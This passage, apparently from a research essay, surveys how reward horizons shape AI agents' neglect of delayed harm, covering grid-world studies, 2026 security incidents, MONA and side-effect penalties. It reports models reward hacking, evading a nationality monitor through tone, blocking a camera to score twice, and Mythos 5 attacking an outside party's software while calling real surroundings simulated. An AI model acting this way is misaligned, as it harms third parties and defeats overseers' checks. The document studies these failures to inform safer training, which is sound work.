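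Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored near the floor on both the visible reward and the hidden score, and the gap between the two appeared only later. The table gives approximate scores after training. In Boat Race, an agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track.

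| World and model size | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

In Boat Race, the models stepped back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model's visible reward was close to the maximum, so it can't have incurred the visible penalty often, but its hidden score was 15 points lower. This would fit a policy of avoiding the hazard when a penalty applied and crossing it otherwise, although the 14-billion-parameter runs stopped before fully converging.

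Giving more precise credit to individual steps, showing the models more of their own history and prompting them to explore didn't fix the problem. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models found a rewarding strategy so quickly that they never tried the safe one. In a separate test without training, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, the intended goal, raised its hidden score in Boat Race from −9 to 22. A related model that wrote out longer reasoning reached 48 without that instruction.

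A good hidden score doesn't prove that an agent cares about what the score measures, either. That second model also did well in a test of whether agents avoid a square that may shut them down. It scored well by walking onto the square, but its written reasoning showed that it did so because it mistook the square for an item to collect.

Training gives the agent no reason to avoid damage that the reward omits, whether because nobody is watching, as in these grid worlds, or because the damage comes after a reward cutoff. But the models had little information about what the hazard meant, so the grid worlds can't show how an agent would behave if it understood that a shortcut would flood someone's home next month.

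### The 2026 security incidents

Several incidents in 2026 involved models that did have information about possible harm. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured. A separate incident occurred in July during exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures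 in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's September assessment identifies two recurring problems: recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic restarted the model from points in its own record and edited the evidence. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

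Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran similar experiments on the AISI incident, with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

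Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though it was usually smaller. Of the runs in which models attacked, between 11% and 57% included any explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. So a model can correctly describe an action as harmful when asked and still take it. Pretraining and safety training may likewise teach an agent to answer questions about later damage correctly without making it repair the pipe when it is working on another task.

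Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the newer Claude models in 1% or fewer. The newer Claude models were also much better at recognising that their conduct was being tested, which may partly explain their lower rates.

None of this shows that the end of the episode was the cause. Much of the harm would have begun while the model was still working, so a grader could have penalised it without waiting. If a grader checks only whether the model completed the exercise, harm to outsiders doesn't affect the grade, whether it occurs one second or one year later. Neither organisation reports comparing models that differed only in when their training rewards stopped.

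Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours finishing the task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information about how developers trained the models. Anthropic, which has that information, looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples occurred during reinforcement learning but didn't become more frequent as training went on, which is some evidence against the idea that rewards were steadily teaching the models to reason this way. Adding more training environments aimed at good conduct reduced the biased reasoning.

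### Changing only the cutoff

Researchers could isolate the effect of the cutoff by training copies of one model on identical jobs and changing only the inspection date. Suppose each job offers a shortcut that gains 1 unit but causes a leak that does 10 units of damage after a delay of 1 to 30 simulated days, all equally common. The agent can read the delay in the pipe's specifications. It always finishes work on day 0, and the simulator then runs ahead without it. An inspector checks the buildings worked on by one group of copies on day 5 and those worked on by the other group on day 15. The prompts don't mention the inspection date, and γ is 1, so nothing else about the episode differs.

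The agent has to know the delay. Otherwise, even the day-5 group would face a one-in-six chance of losing 10 units and would learn to avoid every shortcut.

The day-5 group would also receive fewer penalties at first, which might make it more careless in general. To control for this, a third group could have an inspector who comes on day 30 and penalises one in six leaks at random, whatever their delay. This group and the day-5 group would receive the same number of penalties at the start of training, so a later difference between them would have to come from which leaks were penalised.

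After training, the researchers would give every group new jobs with unfamiliar kinds of slow damage, such as a scheduling error that makes patients miss appointments. They would also state an inspection date different from the one in training. The table shows what an agent from the day-5 group should do if it is told that the inspection is on day 15.

| What guides the agent | Damage on day 3 | Damage on day 10 | Damage on day 30 |
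|---|---|---|---|
| A learned rule that damage after day 5 doesn't matter | avoids it | takes the shortcut | takes the shortcut |
| Reward on the current episode | avoids it | avoids it | takes the shortcut |
| Reward in later episodes too | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it only if it could lower a later reward |
| Concern about the damage itself | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |

If the cutoff shapes what agents care about, the day-5 and day-15 groups should differ most on damage that appears between those dates. If both groups avoid damage at every delay, either their concern from earlier training has survived or they have generalised from the leaks that training did penalise. Repeating the experiment with starting models that have and haven't had character training would help distinguish these explanations. Each group would need several independent training runs, because random variation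 in a single run can affect all of its test results.

The last two rows of the table are the hardest to tell apart. To help distinguish them, the researchers could tell the agent that the company will delete its records after the job and never train on them. If the agent believes this and doesn't suspect a test, it would have little later reward to gain by still avoiding the day-30 damage.

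## Is a short horizon a hazard or a safeguard?

A short horizon leaves slow damage uncounted, but some AI safety researchers still want agents to have one. An agent that gains nothing from later rewards has no reason to learn long plans for getting them, and long plans are the hardest for people to check. These researchers worry more that an agent will interfere with the future to raise its own reward than that it will neglect the future.

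### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical design for such an agent. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types back replies and rewards. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps score 0. The agent chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode, and it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. Seizing power outside would therefore come too late to increase that reward.

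The design has a loophole because the computer stores the rewards in its memory. The agent might come to believe that the stored number is what counts, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, past experience can't rule this belief out. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ memory cells gets a prior weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside world.

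Cohen and colleagues' safety proof needs two main assumptions. First, the agent must include the true environment among the models it considers, which makes the algorithm far too demanding to run. Second, any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent can raise its current reward through the outside world must require more memory than a perfectly accurate model. Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually stops using such models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments for the period before the agent stops using them.

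The agent is just as indifferent to harm outside the room. If the operator asks how to repair a building's pipes, the agent is rewarded for convincing advice, and a leak months later doesn't reduce its reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has a reason to be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct answer. They suggest asking the agent, in a later episode, for the best argument that its proposal will fail. They consider bad advice tolerable because people can find the fault and try again, but this is less true of irreversible damage than of a leaking pipe.

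### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method that needs no sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through a combination of steps that wouldn't earn it separately. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The three objectives below show what training credits to an action $a$ in state $s$ that leads to state $s'$:

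$$\begin{aligned} \text{ordinary:}\quad & r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \\ \text{myopic:}\quad & r(s,a) \\ \text{MONA:}\quad & r(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \end{aligned}$$

The myopic objective is the ordinary one with γ = 0. An agent trained on it alone would never learn to prepare for anything. MONA therefore adds an approval reward $r^A$, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer can be a person, a set of rules or another model, but it must judge the action without seeing what it led to.

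The researchers cut each run into one-step episodes, add the approval and apply a standard training algorithm. The reward counted for each action then stops immediately after it.

MONA can still produce good long-term behaviour if the approval is good. If $r^A$ equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If $r^A$ equals that state's value under a human expert's policy, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert, because it improves on the expert's choice at each step.

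The paper's Theorem 3.1 describes what the agent has a reason to influence. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward the agent is trained to maximise. Under ordinary training, this covers every later state and reward in the episode, while under MONA it covers only the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off later, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

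### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model in the first two. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for a later step also counted towards an earlier one.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness, and the program's score depended mainly on how many of the first model's tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, every test used an already sorted list, and the program returned its input unchanged. This model's measured return was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained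 with MONA had a lower measured return but wrote much better programs.

Trivial tests can still be correct, so it isn't obvious why MONA avoided them. Filan (2025) asked Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner thought that the grader was told to check correctness but probably also scored more comprehensive tests somewhat higher. If it had scored only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would have earned the same reward, and the model's initial habits would have determined which kind it wrote. MONA removed the reward for writing bad tests, but the preference for good ones probably came from the grader.

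In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions scored 1 and wrong ones −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

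The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to summarise the same facts in a more negative tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to base its decision on that tone. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

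The third setting was a small grid world where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera first could push in two boxes and collect two rewards. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, and longer horizons made this trick more common. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the released PPO data.

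| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also corrected an agent that already blocked the camera when training began, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

These agents received unusually good approval, computed from a policy that solved the task perfectly. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Heath replaced the computed approval with simple classifiers trained on recorded runs. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is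 safe.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could judge actions more accurately by waiting to see what they lead to. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan from each summary and used the resulting score as the approval. Although training was still myopic, the model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because a slanted summary now earned a higher reward immediately.

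They therefore rank kinds of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest kind, the overseer judges whether an action would help if the overseer finished the job personally, but this rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be when the agent continues. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the whole run to finish and passes its final reward back to each action, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

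This creates a conflict for anyone who wants training to account for damage that appears slowly. Waiting eight days to inspect the customer records would reveal corruption that no overseer had predicted. But if approval depended on that inspection, the agent would gain by influencing what the inspector finds.

*RLHS* (2025) argues for using outcomes. In its method, evaluators see a simulation of what happens after an AI system gives advice before they rate that advice. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than training on immediate ratings. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this addresses flattery, which takes only one step, but can bring back multi-step hacking. They prefer to have overseers predict outcomes, and to use other methods against single-step problems.

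### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write thorough tests and then a program that simply listed their expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier for people to catch than long plans, provided each step is short enough to evaluate.

The overseer's predictions can also be a weak point. Filan raises an objection that the researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. If the overseer expects a bestseller but doesn't foresee that it will be propaganda, their approval rewards the first step towards the propaganda. The agent could learn a harmful long-term strategy from a series of such mistakes without ever receiving credit for a later reward.

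MONA may also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a brilliant move that baffled top players at first, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm, and advised closer monitoring instead. The security incidents of 2026 weaken that premise, although they don't show that MONA would have prevented them.

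Myopic training also does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act on long-term goals from earlier training even if MONA never rewards it for this. Carlsmith expects training for long-term results to encourage goals that extend beyond the episode, even when episodes are short. Training with approval that favours good long-term plans seems to be an example, so MONA may avoid only part of this risk.

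### No reason to harm, no reason to protect

Krueger and colleagues point out in a footnote that a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them, and may still change them by accident. This distinction applies to every method of this kind. Krueger and colleagues often prefer a learner with neither incentive, because they don't want a system that stops people from changing their minds when they hear a good argument.

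Indifference to later consequences is less suitable for a maintenance agent, because people want it to prevent leaks as well as have no interest in taking over the building. Myopic training can remove the incentive to take over, but the incentive to prevent leaks has to come from another source, such as the overseer's approval or a penalty for side effects.

Suppose an overseer thinks that the maintenance agent's shortcut will cause the 10-unit leak with probability $q$, and deducts $10q$ units immediately. Under MONA, the shortcut then scores

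$$1 - 10q$$

and the proper repair scores 0, so training favours the repair if $q$ is above 10%. The delay $D$ does not appear in this formula. A leak that the overseer expects in five years counts as much as one expected in three steps, even if it comes long after the episode has ended.

If the overseer doesn't foresee the leak, $q$ is 0 and training favours the shortcut at any delay longer than one step. The agent then doesn't learn to avoid even the three-step leak, which the simple TD learner did learn to avoid.

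Myopia itself matters when the agent can interfere with the overseer. Suppose the overseer watches repairs through a camera, and the agent can turn the camera away one step before a repair, losing 0.5 units of reward. The overseer then can't see the repair and makes no deduction. At the reward cutoff, an inspector deducts 10 units for any leak that has already happened. The table assumes γ = 1 and an overseer who is either certain of the leak or unaware of it.

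| Training | Overseer | Leak before the cutoff | Leak after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaware | repairs the pipe | takes the shortcut |
| Ordinary | Foresees the leak | repairs the pipe | turns the camera away, then takes the shortcut |
| Myopic | Unaware | takes the shortcut | takes the shortcut |
| Myopic | Foresees the leak | repairs the pipe | repairs the pipe |

Ordinary training favours turning the camera away because the two steps together score −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, more than the proper repair. Under MONA, turning the camera away scores −0.5 because the later gain doesn't count. But if the designer made each step long enough to include both actions, MONA would also favour turning the camera away.

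### Choosing between the two dangers

Those who favour short horizons can argue that neglect of later consequences is easier to correct than interference with oversight. A myopic agent that repairs a pipe badly has no incentive to hide the fault from next month's inspector. When the pipe leaks, people can find the cause and teach overseers to disapprove of such repairs. An agent trained on long returns may learn to interfere with the inspection. Extending the horizon from a week to a month makes more leaks count towards the agent's return, but it also adds three weeks in which tampering can raise that return.

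The other side can answer that overseers often don't know what to disapprove of. In the 1950s, a competent overseer would probably have approved of insulating pipes with asbestos. Observed outcomes can reveal damage that nobody predicted, and excluding them from the reward removes that source of correction during training. Correcting overseers after an accident may also come too late if thousands of copies of an agent have made the same mistake, or if nobody can undo the damage.

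The better choice therefore depends on how predictable the damage is and how soon it appears. People already know that botched joints leak and that deleting backups is dangerous, so an overseer can penalise these actions at once. A short horizon then reduces the agent's incentive to deceive that overseer later. For side effects that are hard to predict but appear within days, a longer horizon with observed outcomes protects better, as long as the agent can't tamper with the observations. Neither approach would have detected the harm from asbestos, which causes disease decades after exposure.

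## How can later damage be made to count?

Training can penalise a leak only if somebody observes it or estimates its damage before the reward cutoff. Suppose the maintenance agent finishes a job on day 0. A shortcut gains 1 unit but makes a pipe leak on day 150, which does 10 units of damage. A developer can try to include that damage in the reward in several ways, each requiring different knowledge.

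| Method | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|
| Wait and grade later | how long to wait, and whose work caused the leak |
| Charge for the state the agent leaves behind | which signs on day 0 predict a leak |
| Reward the ability to do future tasks | which tasks people may want done in the building |
| Penalise side effects | what would have happened without the agent |
| Simulate the aftermath | how pipes and people behave after the job |

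### Waiting before grading

The developer can wait until after day 150 to assign the grade. As with the customer records, waiting doesn't lengthen the agent's run or reduce the penalty, so the shortcut scores −9 if an inspector finds the leak.

The wait slows training because a learner normally alternates between collecting graded runs and updating its policy. If each of 1,000 updates had to wait 150 days for its grades, training would take about 411 years. The developer could keep updating on whatever grades have arrived, but those would be for actions taken by a much older policy. Algorithms can correct for this by weighting each old run by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the old one was, but the weights soon become extreme. If each of a run's 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, the run gets a weight of about 21,000, and a few such runs dominate the update.

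Waiting also adds noise, because other things go wrong in the building in the meantime. Suppose unrelated costs vary independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 units. Their total over 36 days has a standard deviation of 30 units, the same as in the first example. Detecting the 9-unit difference there took roughly 90 runs of each kind. Detecting the same difference over 150 days takes about 370 runs of each kind.

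An inspector who can trace a leak to a particular joint avoids most of this noise, but tracing is often difficult. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an account of practical experience with rewards for coding agents, reports that developers still mostly extract user feedback from old logs and use it in a later round of training. It treats attributing a final outcome to individual steps as an unsolved problem. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the language model itself judge, after a successful outcome, which actions contributed to it. A model that doesn't know why pipes leak could still attribute a leak to the wrong action.

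Real-world grades are also hard to use with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. A simulator can give eight agents identical copies of a building, but only one agent can repair a given real pipe.

When the outcome is a change in someone's life, the developer has to ask that person about it. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes contacting consenting users days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models and later, if the measures prove valid, to train them. Critics reply that such answers are sparse, biased and a risk to privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but point out that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which also have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody audits. Theirs is a position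 paper and doesn't report a model trained this way.

Old records can remove the wait, because a building repaired two years ago has already had time to leak. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses this idea to train models to forecast real events whose outcomes are already known. The model is given only information from before the date of its prediction, and its reward depends only on what happened afterwards. Records are harder to use for training an agent that acts, because they contain the result of the repair somebody chose in the past, not the result of the repair the agent would choose now. They are better suited to training a forecaster, which can then grade the agent's work on day 0.

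### Charging for the state left behind

Engineers face a similar problem in model predictive control, a method for running machines such as chemical plants and vehicles. At every step, the controller uses a model of the machine to plan the next $N$ steps, carries out only the first action and then plans again. It picks the plan with the lowest value of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) + V_f(x_N)$$

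where $\ell$ is the cost of one step, $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ is the action and $V_f$ is the terminal cost, a charge for the state in which the plan ends. Without the terminal cost, a controller that plans two seconds ahead might drive a car at full speed towards a wall three seconds away. It would notice the wall on a later plan, when it might no longer have room to brake.

If $V_f$ equals the lowest cost achievable from the final state onwards, the short plan is as good as one that never ends. Engineers seldom know that cost exactly, so they often use the cost of a simple backup controller that they know works near the target, and require every plan to end where the backup can take over. The best controller does at least as well as the backup, so this terminal cost may be too high but not too low.

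A developer can add the same kind of term to the maintenance agent's reward by penalizing it on day 0 for every botched pipe in the building, according to how likely the pipe is to leak. The shortcut then scores the same as it would under MONA with an overseer who makes the same estimate. But the overseer evaluates each action, while the terminal penalty depends on the building's condition, so the agent also gains by fixing old faults that it didn't cause. Partial-episode bootstrapping adds a similar term, but the learner has to estimate it from experience. A term supplied by the developer works even if no training episode has included a leak.

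The designer then has to know which features of the final state matter. *Interlock* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but leaves the traveller's schedule and budget out of date. Its method lists the records that each decision should change and trains only on runs in which the agent updated all of them. The same approach would cover the corrupted customer records if somebody had put the clean-up job on the list.

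### When an early sign stands in for the leak

If nobody can tell a botched joint from a sound one by looking, the developer needs a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. Doctors, for example, use blood pressure to estimate the risk of a stroke years later. For pipes, the surrogate could be a pressure test on day 0.

Suppose old records show that 90% of pipes that fail the test later leak, compared with 2% of those that pass. The developer can then deduct 9 units for a failed test and 0.2 for a passed one. If 80% of botched joints fail, the shortcut's average penalty is $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 7.24$ units, so it scores −6.24. A proper repair that always passes scores −0.2, so training favours it 150 days before any leak.

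This requires that the agent's choices affect later leaks only through what the test measures, and that the relationship in the old records still holds. Suppose the agent discovers a quick sealant that keeps a botched joint tight for a week. The joint passes the test, so the shortcut scores +0.8, but the pipe still leaks on day 150. The plumbers in the records had no reason to use such a sealant, so no one could have found the problem from the records.

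Medicine has a well-known case of a surrogate that failed. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many such beats were more likely to die suddenly. A controlled trial then found that patients who took two of these drugs died more often than those who took a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

Anderson and colleagues compare three signals developers could use for conversations. The one that takes the fewest resources is a score for single replies, based on qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as supporting users emotionally without endorsing everything they believe. Researchers would still have to check whether these scores predict outcomes that matter. Training a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part takes more resources. Comparing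 whole conversations by how much people later regret them takes the most, and developers would again have to wait for the results.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Both a list of features and a surrogate require the designer to decide in advance what counts as damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a different idea: damage matters because it stops people from doing something later. Their agent receives an extra reward for leaving the environment in a state where it could still complete other tasks. When an episode ends in state $s$, this reward is

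$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy takes to complete it from $s$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter. At each step before the end, the agent receives the same quantity multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The method treats every possible state as an equally likely goal, so the designer doesn't have to guess the next task. An agent that breaks a vase loses reward for every goal in which the vase is whole.

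For the maintenance agent, suppose a quarter of future tasks need a sound pipe, and each takes 10 steps. If the agent takes the shortcut, whoever does one of these tasks must first spend 20 steps replacing the joint. At γ = 0.99, the value of each such task falls from 0.90 to 0.74, which lowers the sum by about 0.04. $\beta$ must exceed about 24 for this loss to outweigh the shortcut's gain of 1 unit.

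The loss is small because $V_i^*$ assumes that the next worker acts optimally, and so knows the joint is faulty and replaces it before day 150. A real worker would see an apparently sound pipe and leave it alone, and it would leak. The method therefore handles irreversible damage better than a hidden fault that somebody could easily have fixed in time.

Rewarding future options also gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can complete a task that involves it, so the agent gains by taking the dish off the belt. A maintenance agent might likewise lock tenants out of their kitchen to keep it in working order.

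The correction is to ignore tasks that would have become impossible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode and ends up in state $s'$. The first agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. Without randomness, the value of task $i$ becomes

$$V_i^*(s, s') = \min\big(V_i^*(s),\, V_i^*(s')\big)$$

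The agent no longer earns extra reward for saving the sushi, because the customer eats it in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in environments without randomness, no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline does.

They tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path. In another, the agent must push a box out of its way, either into a corner or to a spot where it can still be moved. In the last two, the agent collects coins among two or three boxes. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

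| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
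| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return to the start failed whenever the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin. The agent then lost that reward whatever it did, so it had no reason to avoid further damage. The exact future-task method with a baseline avoided every problem, but the neural network that approximated it was less reliable. The side effects in these worlds happen as soon as the agent acts, so the results don't show how the method would handle delayed damage, such as that from a slow leak.

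### Follow-on tasks for coding agents

More recently, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the later usefulness of code in real software. For *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, they took 1,377 programming tasks and removed some working functions from each program. A coding agent rewrote the functions. A second run of the agent then tried to fix the task's original problem, both in the resulting code and in code where human programmers had written those functions. Both versions passed the existing tests.

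The agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7, whose success rate fell from 45.2% to 32.0% on a benchmark drawn from professional software. In a few combinations the agents did better on agent-written code, and Patel and colleagues ran each case only once. Still, in 64% of the 454 cases where the two versions led to different results, the agents did better on the human code.

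Standard measures of code quality, such as the number of possible paths through a function, mostly failed to explain the difference. Subtle changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted it better. The standard measures are proxies for how much work the code will take to maintain, so rewarding agents for improving them might have achieved little. A more direct measure is to give the code to another agent and see what it can do with it.

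Success on follow-on tasks is also a noisy measurement. If a careless change lowers the success rate from 45% to 32%, detecting the effect takes roughly 110 follow-on runs for each version. The change must also be able to affect the tasks chosen. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) adds that later work can suffer either because the earlier code is hard to build on or because it already fails some tests. These causes need different remedies, so a reward that records only failure on the next task would give little guidance about what to change.

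Patel and colleagues didn't train agents on their measure, but *CODESKILL* (2026) uses a similar signal in training. A model writes reusable instructions for a coding agent whose parameters stay fixed. Part of the model's reward depends on how the agent's performance on a related task differs with and without the instructions. The model is therefore rewarded for an effect that appears only after it has finished writing them.

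### Penalising side effects

The future-task reward grew out of earlier attempts to subtract a penalty for changing the environment unnecessarily. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the penalty measures how much harder it has become to reach other states. Let $R(x; y)$ be close to 1 if an agent in state $x$ can reach state $y$ quickly and 0 if it never can. The relative reachability penalty compares the actual state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$:

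$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it costs more.

When an agent is penalized for deviating from a baseline, its behavior depends on which baseline the designer chooses. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent every change, including the customer eating the meal. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent done nothing since the start, the agent may undo its own good work. In one test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. It then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent and so keeping it whole counted as a deviation.

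Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that one step. Their method, attainable utility preservation, also replaces reachability with the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals $R_i$:

$$\text{penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing)\,\big|$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $Q_{R_i}$ is the action-value function for goal $i$. The goals can be random. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five were enough in their grid worlds, probably because breaking things interferes with many goals at once.

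The comparison with a single step of inaction can badly underestimate a delayed effect, as Turner and colleagues show with an off-switch. A robot will shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives 1 unit for every step that the robot stays on. Disabling the switch on the first step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing nothing on that step seems to be worth almost as much, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the best policy for the auxiliary goal would simply disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore

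$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1$$

The relevant comparison is between staying on forever and shutting down. This comparison would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 units instead of 1 at the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments.

A botched pipe joint creates the same problem. If one auxiliary goal is to keep the floor dry, the best policy for that goal would replace the joint tomorrow. The penalty for the shortcut is then roughly the value lost by making one replacement, even though the agent does not plan to replace the joint.

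Turner and colleagues address this with a rollout, which simulates the agent taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps. They compare the final state with that of a second simulation, in which the agent does nothing throughout. In the off-switch world, the robot is still on at the end of one simulation and off at the end of the other, so the penalty is large. The method avoided the side effect in all five test worlds with rollouts, but without them it failed in the off-switch world.

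However, a rollout that stops on day 100 is too short to catch the leak, because the pipe is still dry and the best policy could still replace it. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 method instead compares the two simulations at every later step $k$, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. For lasting damage that begins after $D$ steps, these weights add up to $\gamma^D$. At γ = 0.99 per day, a leak that starts on day 150 therefore gets only about 22% of the penalty for one that starts immediately, so discounting again shrinks the penalty for delayed damage.

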